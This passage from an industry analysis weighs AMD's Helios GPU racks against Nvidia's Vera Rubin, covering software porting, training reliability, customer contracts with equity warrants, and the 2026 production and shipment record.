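Coding agents also need GPUs to test their code, and one engineer may run dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's developers have less than a tenth as many stable clusters as Nvidia's. In the week of the launch, vLLM's testing on AMD hardware got worse because managers had moved machines to other work. Coding agents will help AMD less than they could until it has more test machines, and Nvidia can use the same agents.

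Anthropic is the most prominent partner in this effort. Under their agreement, AMD and Anthropic engineers will use Claude to tune workloads for Instinct GPUs and speed up ROCm development. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its computing, said at the launch that he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware.

The story is believable because much of ROCm is open source, so an agent can read the code behind an error and correct it. Shan and colleagues had a similar experience when a team of two or three people used agents to fix AMD-specific faults in vLLM on the day a model was released.

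But Brown's anecdote is weak evidence about Helios. It leaves out the type and number of GPUs, the speed and the accuracy. The weekend's work was for inference, not training, and getting a model to answer is an early step in a port. Tuning it for thousands of users takes longer. Anthropic also had a head start over a lab that has only ever used CUDA, because it already serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic had just agreed to buy from AMD, which gave it a reason to tell a favorable story.

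### What frontier training demands

Training needs kernels that inference doesn't use. For each layer, an inference program multiplies the input by the weights once. A training program also does this, then does a second multiplication to pass the error back to the previous layer and a third to calculate the correction to the weights. Each multiplication needs a fast, accurate kernel.

All the racks in a training run also have to stay synchronized. If one rack in a hundred runs 10% slow, an inference service loses about 0.1% of its output, while a training run can lose almost 10%. If a rack fails completely, the run stops. Engineers therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state, and restart from the latest one.

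A rough calculation shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a run uses 100 racks, saving a checkpoint pauses it for 2 minutes and a restart takes 20. A common rule for the best interval between checkpoints is:

interval = √(2 × saving time × average time between faults in the whole run)

| Average time between faults in one rack | In the whole run | Best checkpoint interval | Training time lost |
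|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 14.4 hours | 59 minutes | 9% |
| 10 days | 2.4 hours | 24 minutes | 31% |

The lost time includes saving checkpoints, restarting, and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint. An inference service with the same 20-minute restarts would lose less than 0.2% of its capacity even in the second case, because the other 99 racks would keep working. A rack can therefore be reliable enough for inference but a poor choice for frontier training.

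Helios limits some of these losses through the rerouting and isolated GPU groups described earlier, and a technician can replace a compute tray without shutting down the rack. Isolated groups help when a rack runs several small jobs, but a frontier training run would be a single job across every group, so a fault in one would force the whole run to restart from the last checkpoint. AMD's description doesn't include a fault rate, which a buyer needs for the calculation above.

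### The evidence on training so far

AMD's published training results all come from older GPUs. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the June 2026 MLPerf training round, AMD trained Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, using eight MI355Xs for each, and finished within about 5% of Nvidia's B200. Both models are small by frontier standards, neither is a mixture of experts, and eight GPUs fit in one server.

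The same round included AMD's first training results on more than one server. The largest, a joint entry with Oracle, used 512 MI300Xs to train an image generator. Nvidia submitted results on 8,192 GPUs, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark*. AMD's entry matched the largest for that image model in GPU count, so it is a fair sign that AMD's software scales to a few hundred GPUs. The training run doesn't test the traffic between experts in large language models.

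In the same round, the Llama 2 70B run missed MLPerf's quality target when AMD used the 4-bit MXFP4 format throughout, so its engineers switched to FP8 partway through. Arunachalam and colleagues traced most of the instability to calculating the weight corrections. The MI455X's new scale formats may help, but buyers should plan long runs around FP8 speed until someone demonstrates 4-bit training of a large model on the new chip.

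Several companies train models on AMD hardware. In late 2025, AMD told investors that Cohere was training its Command models on MI300Xs and that IBM and Zyphra would train several generations of models on a large MI300X cluster. Those projects show that ROCm can support long training runs, though the MI300X uses a different instruction set from Helios's GPUs and lacks the rack's 72-GPU network.

Meta had begun testing workloads on Helios racks by July, and Anthropic plans to train on them from 2027. In November, Su said that demand for Instinct GPUs had grown for both training and inference, but she named no training run on Helios. The lack of a public training run is only weak evidence against the rack, because customers had had it for a few months at most and labs rarely describe their training clusters.

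A company that needs Helios for frontier training should therefore ask for a trial on several racks before it commits. The trial should run the company's own training program for at least two weeks. The company's engineers should disconnect a link, remove a tray and stop a GPU, then measure how long the run takes to recover and check whether its results still match those of an uninterrupted run.

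### Signs that a port is failing

Missing kernels are usually the first problem. The program may stop with an error that names the unsupported operation, or it may switch to a slow general-purpose kernel without a warning. A profiler, which records how long each kernel takes, will reveal the switch by showing a minor operation using an unexpected share of the time. When AMD replaced one such kernel in its image-model training, the whole run became 28% faster.

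**Low utilization** means that the GPUs do far less useful arithmetic than their peak allows. For training, engineers count about six operations for each active weight and token. If a Helios rack trained a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active weights, at 2 million tokens a second, the result would be:

6 × 37 billion × 2 million = 0.44 exaflops

0.44 ÷ 1.45 exaflops (the FP8 peak) = 31%

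Vera Rubin would match Helios's training rate on the same model if it reached 35% of its own, lower peak arithmetic throughput, which would cancel AMD's 15% lead. Token generation should instead be measured by the share of memory bandwidth in use.

**Numerical mismatch** means that the same weights and input give different results on the two systems. Tiny differences are normal because the GPUs add numbers in a different order. Engineers should compare each layer's output to find where a larger difference begins, then compare scores on the company's own tasks. For training, they should run both systems from the same checkpoint with the same data and check whether the error curves separate.

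Hangs happen when one GPU never joins a collective operation and the others wait for it. They are easy to miss because a waiting GPU can show full utilization. The time since the last completed training step or generated token is a better warning sign than utilization. The logs should also record which operation each GPU entered last, so that engineers can tell a software fault from a bad cable.

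## Reading the customer contracts and the price after equity

AMD's customers have announced plans for about 14 gigawatts of its GPUs, but only two of those gigawatts are binding according to AMD's filings, one for OpenAI and one for Meta. Both companies can earn AMD shares as they buy. At AMD's share price in early November 2026, OpenAI's shares could be worth more than half of what it pays for its hardware. A buyer without such terms pays the full price and will probably wait longer for delivery.

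### What each customer has committed to

| Customer | Announced | Size | Start | Wording | Binding part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | fourth quarter of 2026 | "expects" | first 1 GW |
| Meta | February 2026 | up to 6 GW | second half of 2026 | "up to" | first 1 GW |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | up to 2 GW | first half of 2027 | "up to" | none disclosed |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | not disclosed | second half of 2026 | plans an Azure service | none disclosed |
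| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs at first | third quarter of 2026 | plans a first deployment | none disclosed |

A gigawatt is about 4,100 Helios racks at the 3.4 kilowatts per GPU used earlier, so Oracle's 50,000 GPUs come to about 0.17 gigawatts.

AMD disclosed the binding amounts for OpenAI and Meta in two filings with the US securities regulator, *Form 8-K* (2025) and *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Both agreements cover several generations of GPUs, so many of the later gigawatts may not use Helios racks with the MI455X. OpenAI's Katti said at the July launch that the company also plans to use the MI500, which AMD expects to release in 2027.

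The Anthropic announcement is looser. AMD gives a start date for the first gigawatt but no completion date, and it names no minimum purchase. "Up to 2 gigawatts" would still be accurate if Anthropic bought much less.

The size of Microsoft's plan is not public. Arkolith's *AMD's Anthropic Deal Turns MI450 Into a 2 GW Test* lists the product as ND MI455X v7, a type of Azure virtual machine for inference. Microsoft had skipped AMD's two previous GPU generations, which Shan and colleagues blame on unreliable memory and poor software in the MI300X. Its return is a good sign for AMD, but Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Azure's Helios racks. Purchases that other companies make on OpenAI's behalf count toward its six-gigawatt agreement, so that total could include some of Microsoft's racks.

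Meta's later gigawatts look the least certain. Most of its orders are for the half-size GPU described earlier, which Meta's engineers chose for recommendation systems. Shan and colleagues say that TBD Lab, the Meta group that builds large language models, had no part in that choice and doesn't want the chip. They expect the lab to prefer Nvidia's Rubin unless Meta switches to the full MI455X.

### How the warrants work

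A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Meta got a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price four months later. AMD (2026) reported 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of January, which explains the common description of each deal as a 10% stake:

160 million ÷ 1,630 million = 9.8%

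New shares also increase AMD's share count, so OpenAI would own 8.9% of AMD after exercising its whole warrant. If Meta exercised its whole warrant too, OpenAI would own 8.2%, and the two customers together would own about 16%.

Neither company can simply claim the shares. The warrants vest in portions, called tranches, and each tranche has to pass three tests:

1. **Purchases.** The first tranche vests once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt to OpenAI, or shipped it in Meta's case. Full vesting requires six gigawatts.
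2. **AMD's share price.** Each warrant has a series of price targets, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
3. **Other conditions.** The customer has to meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise a vested tranche.

Some early press reports made the first vesting condition sound easier to meet than it is. RTÉ, for example, wrote that OpenAI's first tranche would vest after the initial shipment of MI450 chips. The filing requires the whole first gigawatt, so nothing vests after only the first few hundred racks.

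AMD redacted the size of each tranche, the lower price targets and the other conditions in OpenAI's warrant, so an outsider can't calculate what OpenAI would receive if it bought only the gigawatt it is bound to buy.

OpenAI's warrant expires on October 5, 2030, and Meta's on February 23, 2031. OpenAI loses any unvested shares when its warrant expires, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because of a breach. To earn all the shares, OpenAI has to buy six gigawatts within about four years of the first deployments, or about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

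The one-cent price makes the warrant almost equivalent to free shares. OpenAI doesn't need cash to exercise it, because it can give up some of the shares instead. At a share price of $466.84, it would give up about 3,400 shares and keep the other 159,996,600.

The warrant's tax clause treats the arrangement as a "sales discount or allowance", which is also the most useful way for a buyer to think about it. OpenAI pays AMD for the racks first and later gets part of the price back in shares, whose value nobody knows in advance.

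### What OpenAI pays at two share prices

The size of that discount depends mostly on AMD's share price. AMD closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the deal, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. It closed at $466.84 on November 2, 2026, after falling about 18% in two trading days, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026).

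At the midpoint of the reported rack price of $5 million to $5.5 million, the hardware costs about $21.4 billion per gigawatt. AMD's own forecast suggests a somewhat lower figure. VectorShift's automated summary of AMD's November 2025 earnings call puts potential revenue from the OpenAI deal at well over $100 billion, or more than $16.7 billion per gigawatt. That revenue may exclude parts of the rack that other companies sell.

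The table assumes that OpenAI buys all six gigawatts and receives all 160 million shares.

| | AMD at $164.67 | AMD at $466.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $26.3 billion | $74.7 billion |
| Value per gigawatt | $4.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of the hardware price | 20% | 58% |
| Hardware price after equity, per gigawatt | $17.0 billion | $9.0 billion |

Both columns are somewhat artificial, because the final tranche doesn't vest until AMD's share price reaches $600. OpenAI would hold all the shares at a lower price only if AMD had met every target and its share price had then fallen.

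The second column still shows that the discount almost tripled in the 13 months after OpenAI signed the deal, without any change to the contract. At the November price, the discount was worth about $42,000 per GPU, or $0.97 per GPU-hour over five years. The purchase price of a rack is about $1.67 per GPU-hour over the same period, so OpenAI's net hardware cost would be about $0.70 per GPU-hour.

### SemiAnalysis's 105% rebate

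Shan and colleagues argue that AMD's shares could give OpenAI and Meta a rebate of close to 105%, in effect giving them the racks for free and paying them 5% on top. They say the full rebate requires a $600 share price and enough purchases, and would make the cost of Helios tokens "practically negative".

At $600, the 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. For that to be 105% of the hardware cost, a gigawatt of hardware would have to cost $15.2 billion. That is about $3.7 million per rack, well below the reported price. With the other estimates, the rebate is large but doesn't cover the whole cost:

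$16 billion ÷ $21.4 billion (reported rack price) = 75%

$16 billion ÷ $16.7 billion (AMD's revenue forecast) = 96%

The second figure is an upper limit, since AMD forecast "well over" $100 billion. But a customer as large as OpenAI probably pays less than the rack price reported in the press, and the warrant's value has no cap. If AMD's shares rose to about $800, the rebate would reach 100% even at the reported price. The 105% figure is therefore at the optimistic end of a plausible range.

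The 75% rebate also depends on OpenAI buying five more gigawatts than it has promised, meeting conditions that AMD hasn't published, and then selling the shares near the top price. Selling 160 million shares could itself push the price down. If OpenAI pays for the racks three years before it sells the shares, $16 billion in shares is worth only $12.7 billion at the time of payment, using a discount rate of 8% a year. That reduces the rebate to 59%.

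The claim about negative token costs is harder to defend. A 105% rebate on the purchase price would be worth $1.75 per GPU-hour. The earlier estimate of the total cost was about $2.45, so about $0.70 would remain before counting the building and staff. Tokens would be very cheap for OpenAI, but they would still cost something unless the shares also paid for the rest of the data center.

AMD's existing shareholders pay for the discount, because the warrants would reduce their share of the company. They have still done well so far. RTÉ put AMD's market value at $267 billion just before the OpenAI deal, and at the November price it was about $760 billion. Both warrants together would be worth $149 billion at that price. If the two deals caused even a third of the increase, shareholders gained more than they would give up.

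### Anthropic, Nvidia and circular financing

AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in its customer Anthropic "in the future", which would give AMD a stake in Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, pay AMD cash and receive stakes in AMD.

AMD's investment helps Anthropic pay for racks, but it isn't a discount if AMD pays a fair price for the shares, because Anthropic gives up shares of equal value. If Anthropic took the full two gigawatts, the hardware would cost about $43 billion at the reported price, so AMD's investment would cover at most 12% of it. AMD hasn't said when it will invest, at what valuation, or whether the money depends on Anthropic's purchases.

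Critics call this kind of deal circular financing. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the spending as revenue. Sales then look stronger than the underlying demand, and a fall in the value of one company can hurt the other.

The objection fits the Anthropic deal fairly well, but the amount is small compared with the possible order. The OpenAI and Meta deals differ because AMD pays no cash. OpenAI has to raise the full price from its own revenue, investors or lenders before it earns any shares. When it sells the shares, the money comes from other stock market investors.

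OpenAI and Meta have less incentive to buy more racks when AMD's shares fall. A slump in AI stocks would therefore weaken that incentive just as money became harder to raise.

The cost of the customer warrants can also be easy to miss in AMD's accounts. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on AMD's November earnings call, notes that the warrants cause large non-cash changes in profit under standard US accounting rules. AMD's adjusted profit and free cash flow exclude these changes.

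Nvidia also invests in its customers, so choosing Vera Rubin doesn't avoid circular financing. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed Nvidia systems. Two months later, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, twice AMD's maximum investment in that company. Both deals resemble AMD's investment in Anthropic more than AMD's warrants, because Nvidia would pay cash for a stake in the customer.

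### Second supplier or purchased demand

How strongly these orders suggest that Helios is good depends on why the labs placed them. Other buyers can take some confidence from the orders if the labs mainly want a second supplier, but much less if AMD is mainly using equity to buy demand.

The labs' behavior supports the first explanation. Anthropic already used AMD's MI355X before it agreed to deploy Helios, and Brown said that a range of hardware lets Anthropic match each workload to the right machine. Converge Digest (2026) reports that AI developers more broadly are moving away from relying on one supplier. It also lists a May 2026 deal between Anthropic and a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic is adding AMD hardware while continuing to use Nvidia's.

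A second supplier also gives a lab leverage over Nvidia. Once its software runs well on Helios, the lab can credibly threaten to move its next order to AMD, which gives Nvidia a reason to offer a better price or an earlier delivery. The evidence for this is indirect because the prices these labs pay Nvidia are private.

Demand has also grown since the deals. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) wrote that leading customers' forecasts for the MI450 series exceeded its initial expectations. Su said in November that customers had since expanded their deployment plans again. AMD has an interest in saying so, but the shortage of supply suggests that the demand is real.

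The best evidence for the second explanation is in the warrant, which describes the shares as "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement" and an incentive for substantial purchases. Meta then received the same number of shares at the same price, with the same final share-price target of $600. The three largest orders of publicly known size all came with an equity deal. Microsoft is the most important customer without a disclosed equity deal, but its order is weaker evidence of independent demand if OpenAI is the main user.

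In effect, AMD gave OpenAI shares in return for both an order and an endorsement of a rack that didn't yet exist. Su said in November 2025 that interest in Helios had grown after the OpenAI and Oracle announcements, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

Both explanations are probably true, but the equity matters more for the size of the OpenAI and Meta deals than for the decision to try AMD. OpenAI had worked with AMD since the MI300X, two chip generations before the warrant. A lab that only wanted leverage could have bought far less than a gigawatt.

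The Anthropic deal is the better sign for other buyers. For each gigawatt, OpenAI and Meta could each receive $16 billion in shares at a $600 share price, while Anthropic gets at most $2.5 billion and gives AMD a stake in return. By July 2026, AMD could apparently attract a leading lab while offering much less generous financial terms. Morningstar's *AMD* is positive about Anthropic becoming AMD's third leading AI customer, after OpenAI and Meta. The sign will be stronger once Anthropic makes a binding commitment or takes delivery of its first gigawatt.

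### Price and delivery for other buyers

A buyer without equity should use the full quoted price and ignore any token cost that includes the rebate. This matters most for a company that plans to compete with OpenAI in selling tokens, because at the November share price, after the rebate, the racks would cost OpenAI less than half as much as they would cost an ordinary buyer.

A customer that asks AMD for the same discount in cash instead of shares is unlikely to get it. AMD forecast an adjusted gross margin of about 55% for the fourth quarter of 2026, so its goods cost about 45% of their price to produce. A 58% cash discount would leave AMD with 42% of the price, less than the cost of production. That margin covers the whole company, and the margin on Helios may well be lower.

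A smaller buyer can still ask for terms that cost AMD less:

- a lower price on later racks if the buyer reaches a certain volume
- engineers from AMD to help move and tune the buyer's software
- free or discounted spare parts
- a price cut if AMD sells the same configuration to a similar customer for less

For a small buyer, the wait may be a bigger problem than the price. The first gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, plus Oracle's 50,000 GPUs, add up to about 13,000 racks at the standard size, not counting Microsoft's order. An order for 20 racks would equal less than 0.2% of that total. AMD's management said in November that demand exceeded supply and that the limits were wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging.

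OpenAI and Meta also have a reason to push for early delivery, since their warrants expire and each further gigawatt brings them closer to receiving more shares. No public terms give them formal priority over other customers, but a supplier short of parts would probably serve its largest binding contracts first. A small buyer should therefore plan to be served after them unless its own contract gives it priority.

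Meta's order may use less of the shared supply than its size suggests. Meta's half-size GPU has six stacks of eight memory layers, or 48 in total, while the full MI455X has twelve stacks of twelve, or 144. Each of Meta's GPUs therefore needs a third as many memory layers, which are the scarcest material.

Smaller buyers can get around the queue by renting from a smaller cloud company, which may be faster than ordering a rack. AMD's launch release names several as Helios customers, including TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale. Buyers can also order from a server maker such as HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro. They should ask whether AMD has already allocated GPUs to that manufacturer for their order, and should get a delivery date with a penalty for delay and a right to cancel.

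The queue could also shorten quickly. Ten of the twelve gigawatts in the OpenAI and Meta agreements are optional, and a lower AMD share price would make those ten less attractive. A buyer who doesn't need racks until late 2027 should therefore avoid a long commitment at 2026 prices, or ask for a clause that lowers the price if AMD's general prices fall before delivery.

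## What "full production" meant and what had shipped by December 2026

AMD made its first commercial shipments of Helios in the third quarter of 2026, as it had promised in July. By early November, five large customers had racks online, according to AMD. As of early December, none appears to have said it was serving its own users from Helios, and AMD hasn't published a rack count. A rough estimate based on its revenue forecast is several hundred racks for the fourth quarter. Nvidia was well ahead, with about $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue in the quarter to October 25, more than twice the revenue of AMD's whole data center segment in AMD's third quarter.

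### From a finished chip design to useful work

After engineers finish a chip design, a rack-scale system goes through seven stages:

1. **Samples.** The chip factory makes a small batch. The designer looks for faults and gives some chips to important customers, who start adapting their software.
2. **Chip production.** The factory makes the final design in quantity, and a packaging plant joins the chiplets to their HBM stacks.
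3. **Board and rack assembly.** A manufacturer mounts the GPUs and CPUs in trays, adds switches, cables and cooling, and tests the complete rack.
4. **First paid shipment.** A rack or its main parts leave for a paying customer. Companies call this a revenue shipment.
5. **Installation.** Technicians connect the rack to power, coolant and the data center's network. A rack that is "online" has reached this point.
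6. **Customer acceptance.** The customer runs its own programs, checks speed, accuracy and fault rates, and decides whether to trust the rack with production use, meaning real users or a real training run.
7. **Volume ramp.** Output rises from the first shipments to the planned steady rate.

The stages overlap, so AMD can increase output while the first customers are still testing. It also overlapped the early stages on purpose. The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* describes how AMD's engineers put hot plates in the rack in place of CPUs and GPUs to test the cooling long before the chips existed. The manufacturer tests every component and then the assembled rack, and AMD tests the shipping process to make sure a rack survives the journey.

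AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion to get the engineers for this work, then sold ZT's factories to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, for $3 billion. The Next Platform is fairly sure that Sanmina builds the first Helios racks.

"Full production" has no standard definition. For Helios in July, the most natural reading is that factories were making the final chips and had begun to assemble racks from them. The phrase can't have included paid shipments, because Lisa Su said in the same speech that those would start about two months later. It also didn't specify how many racks the factories could build, since a line could be in full production whether it finished five racks a week or 200.

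### The dispute of February 2026

The argument over timing began in February, five months before the launch. In an article on InferenceX v2, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would make only engineering samples and a low volume of Helios racks in the second half of 2026. It blamed "manufacturing delays" and did not expect the mass production ramp or the first "production tokens" (output from racks in production use rather than in tests) until the second quarter of 2027.

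AMD denied any delay. Anush Elangovan, a vice president for software, wrote that the assessment was wrong and that Helios was "on target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Rumors had blamed overheating for a delay, but Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data center business, told investors on a call that the rack had no significant thermal issue and that AMD had dealt with that risk long before. He said he was "highly confident" that output would reach high volume before the end of 2026.

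The denial deserved to be taken seriously. The Next Platform pointed out that AMD had reported results on February 3 without mentioning a delay, and that hiding a delay this big would have got the company in trouble with the US securities regulator. A problem could still have come up after that. The hot-plate tests also support what Norrod said about cooling, but they couldn't reveal faults in the finished chips or in the links between them.

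Tom's Hardware suggested that UALink might be the cause, because Astera Labs had just said that UALink systems would ramp in 2027. But UALink is unlikely to explain a delay to the first Helios racks, which use UALoE instead.

AMD and SemiAnalysis both expected some racks in the second half of 2026, but they disagreed about how many there would be and when customers would put them to real use. Neither said how many racks counted as "low" or "high" volume, so the dispute over volume is still hard to settle.

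### AMD's schedule in July and August

At the July 23 launch, Su said the first shipments would come at the end of the third quarter, and she later specified September. Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* says AMD planned a broader ramp in the fourth quarter, and Fierce Network reported from the same keynote that the ramp would continue into 2027. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Sachin Katti expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" from late in the year.

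AMD had been giving lead customers samples of its MI450-series GPUs since the spring, according to Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*. AMD wrote in July that Meta had early access to Helios and was already testing it. These systems must have predated the first revenue shipments, so they were probably early units.

AMD uses the word "ramp" loosely too. In the company's second-quarter results on August 4, Su said it was entering the second half of the year as "Helios begins to ramp" (AMD, 2026). The first shipments were still weeks away on AMD's schedule, so she was probably describing factory activity.

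### The November results

AMD's results on November 3 support its July date for first shipments. Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* that AMD highlighted the first revenue shipments of Helios systems on the earnings call. Su also said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online quickly. These claims all come from AMD, but they are still fairly good evidence because a false statement to investors about five named customers would be easy to expose and would harm AMD.

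Su used "in volume" to describe the GPU, which can leave AMD weeks before a manufacturer finishes the rack around it, so the phrase is limited evidence of finished racks.

The growth figures suggest that the first Helios shipments were small compared with the rest of the business. AMD's data center revenue rose 97% from a year earlier, and Kovar reports that server CPU sales more than doubled, both to cloud companies and to other businesses. The rest of the segment, mostly GPUs, must therefore have grown by less than 97%. This isn't surprising, since Helios added revenue only in the last weeks of the quarter.

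For the fourth quarter, Su predicted a large increase in Helios deployments, because server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo would start to ship the rack. The partner shipments matter to smaller customers, who are more likely to buy from these companies than directly from AMD.

### Testing and production use

The clearest information about how customers were using their racks concerns Meta. On October 27, AMD announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them, with a broader deployment to follow "in the near future". In the same announcement, Su said that Helios was "now running at Meta". *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports both statements. Both can be true, because a rack has to run before anyone can test it, but a headline based only on Su's words makes the project sound further along. *AMD Says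 Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that AMD gave neither a date for the broader deployment nor a number of systems.

A week later, Su said customers were running "their latest models and workloads" on Helios. The same day, Reuters' *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026) still described the initial systems as being in testing at Meta. A lab would naturally test a new rack with its latest models, so Su's statement could describe either testing or production use. AMD gave less detail about OpenAI and Microsoft, so production use is harder to rule out for them.

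Meta's testing suggests that acceptance can take more than three months. The company was testing Helios by July and was still testing it at the start of November. It probably spent part of that time on early units with unfinished software. Meta also has more experience with AMD's GPUs than most buyers, since it already uses them in production for training and for its recommendation systems.

In its October announcement, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in Meta's share sale, so it now plans to put cash into Meta as well as Anthropic. Meta described the interest from AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom as nonbinding in its filing, according to EconoTimes.

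Product names can also mislead anyone searching for reports of deliveries. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, wrote that Meta's first "Helion" racks were up and running. From the context, Wheatley clearly meant Helios. Helion is a different AMD rack, with up to 144 Venice CPUs and no GPUs, which AMD expected to ship in the fourth quarter.

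Little news followed in the next month. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026) still listed HPE as "slated to ship" the rack in 2026. The article may repeat HPE's older plans, so it is weak evidence that HPE hadn't started shipping. But no announcement from Dell, Lenovo or Supermicro seems to confirm a shipment either.

Three events would be better evidence of production use than another statement that racks are running. Microsoft could open its Helios virtual machines to any Azure customer, which it would be unlikely to do before accepting the hardware. A lab could say which of its public models runs on Helios. AMD could disclose that OpenAI's first warrant tranche had vested, which can happen only after a full gigawatt is delivered.

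### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Record by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, October 2025: Oracle starts deploying 50,000 GPUs in the third quarter of 2026 | Oracle had its first racks online by November 3 | start close to plan, full number undecided |
| SemiAnalysis, February 2026: samples and low volume in the second half | shipments began in the third quarter, number unknown | undecided |
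| SemiAnalysis: first production tokens only by the second quarter of 2027 | customers ran their own models, but Meta was still testing | undecided, but probably too late |
| SemiAnalysis: mass ramp only by the second quarter of 2027 | AMD expected a large rise in the fourth quarter | undecided |
| AMD, February 2026: high volume in the second half | no rack count | undecided |
| AMD, July 2026: shipments from the end of the third quarter | first revenue shipments in that quarter | held |
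| OpenAI, July 2026: massive scale from late 2026 | first racks online | undecided |
| AMD, November 2026: server makers start shipping in the fourth quarter | no confirmed shipment | undecided |

AMD correctly forecast the date of the first shipments, the only forecast in the table that the public record clearly confirms. SemiAnalysis's prediction about production tokens looks too pessimistic. Racks were running at five customers by early November, and it would be surprising if none of them served real users before the spring. A single customer doing so would disprove the prediction.

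SemiAnalysis could still be right about the mass ramp, because a company can ship its first racks on time and then take another six months to ship them in large numbers.

In October 2025, AMD expected "volume deployment" in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit* gave the third quarter as the start for Oracle. Shipments that begin at the end of that quarter leave only three months for any volume deployment in 2026. This timing could mean that AMD's schedule slipped slightly, or that AMD had always planned to ship the first racks in September.

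### The same stages for Vera Rubin

Nvidia said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in "full production", more than six months before AMD used the phrase for Helios. Nvidia was referring to the chips, judging by a February report in Tom's Hardware. The site wrote that the chips were in mass production, but that Nvidia still had to finalize its server and rack designs and qualify them with customers before volume shipments could start.

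The same article reported a rumor from Evercore, an investment bank, that Nvidia might ship the first racks by the end of June, three to six months early. That doesn't seem to have happened on any scale. CoreWeave's test results in July came from a pre-production rack built by Dell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) treats the quarter that ended October 25 as Vera Rubin's debut. Nvidia's March forecast of shipments in the second half of the year was correct.

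| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in customers' tests | spring 2026 | by February 2026 |
| "Full production" statement | July 23, 2026 | January 2026 |
| Rack in a customer's tests | Meta, by July 2026 | CoreWeave, by July 2026 |
| First reported revenue | quarter to September | quarter to October 25 |
| Time between "full production" and first revenue | about two months | at least six months |
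| Revenue in that quarter | not disclosed | about $20 billion |

AMD and Nvidia used "full production" to describe different stages. AMD said it when Helios was almost ready to ship, while Nvidia said it when Vera Rubin's chips were ready but the rack wasn't. A buyer who had learned from Vera Rubin to expect delivery six months or more after "full production" would have expected Helios in early 2027. A buyer who made the opposite mistake, expecting Vera Rubin two months after Nvidia's statement, would have been worse off, with an empty building from March.

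Specifications can change even after a company says a product is in "full production". Nvidia cut Vera Rubin's memory and link speeds in late October, more than nine months after it first used the phrase. AMD's July statement therefore doesn't guarantee that the Helios figures are final.

Nvidia's lead in volume is much clearer than its lead in time. In its results for the quarter to October 25, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion and announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". The comparison with AMD looks like this:

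Vera Rubin against AMD's whole data center segment: $20 billion ÷ $8.55 billion = 2.3

Nvidia's data center revenue against AMD's: $107.6 billion ÷ $8.55 billion = 12.6

AMD's $8.55 billion includes server CPUs and older GPUs, so the gap between Vera Rubin and Helios was far larger than 2.3 to one. Part of that gap is due to timing, because Nvidia's quarter ended about a month later than AMD's, and Helios had been shipping for only a few weeks when AMD's quarter ended. The fourth quarter will allow a fairer comparison because AMD will sell Helios for all three months.

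Vera Rubin was also still early in its own ramp. It brought in 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and the rest came from Blackwell systems and other products. Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, almost exactly what Vera Rubin earned, so the new rack seems to have added to Blackwell's sales more than it replaced them.

We can convert the $20 billion into a number of racks by assuming that Nvidia received between $5 million and $8 million for each. The lower figure is close to the reported price of Helios. The upper figure is roughly the highest price consistent with SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $3.57 per GPU-hour, under the earlier calculation's assumptions about lifetime, interest, power and network costs.

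$20 billion ÷ $8 million = 2,500 racks

$20 billion ÷ $5 million = 4,000 racks

The true number could be outside this range, since some of the revenue may come from eight-GPU servers or separate parts. Neither Nvidia's $20 billion in revenue nor Su's statements about Helios show how many racks customers had installed and accepted.

### A rough estimate of Helios volume in the fourth quarter

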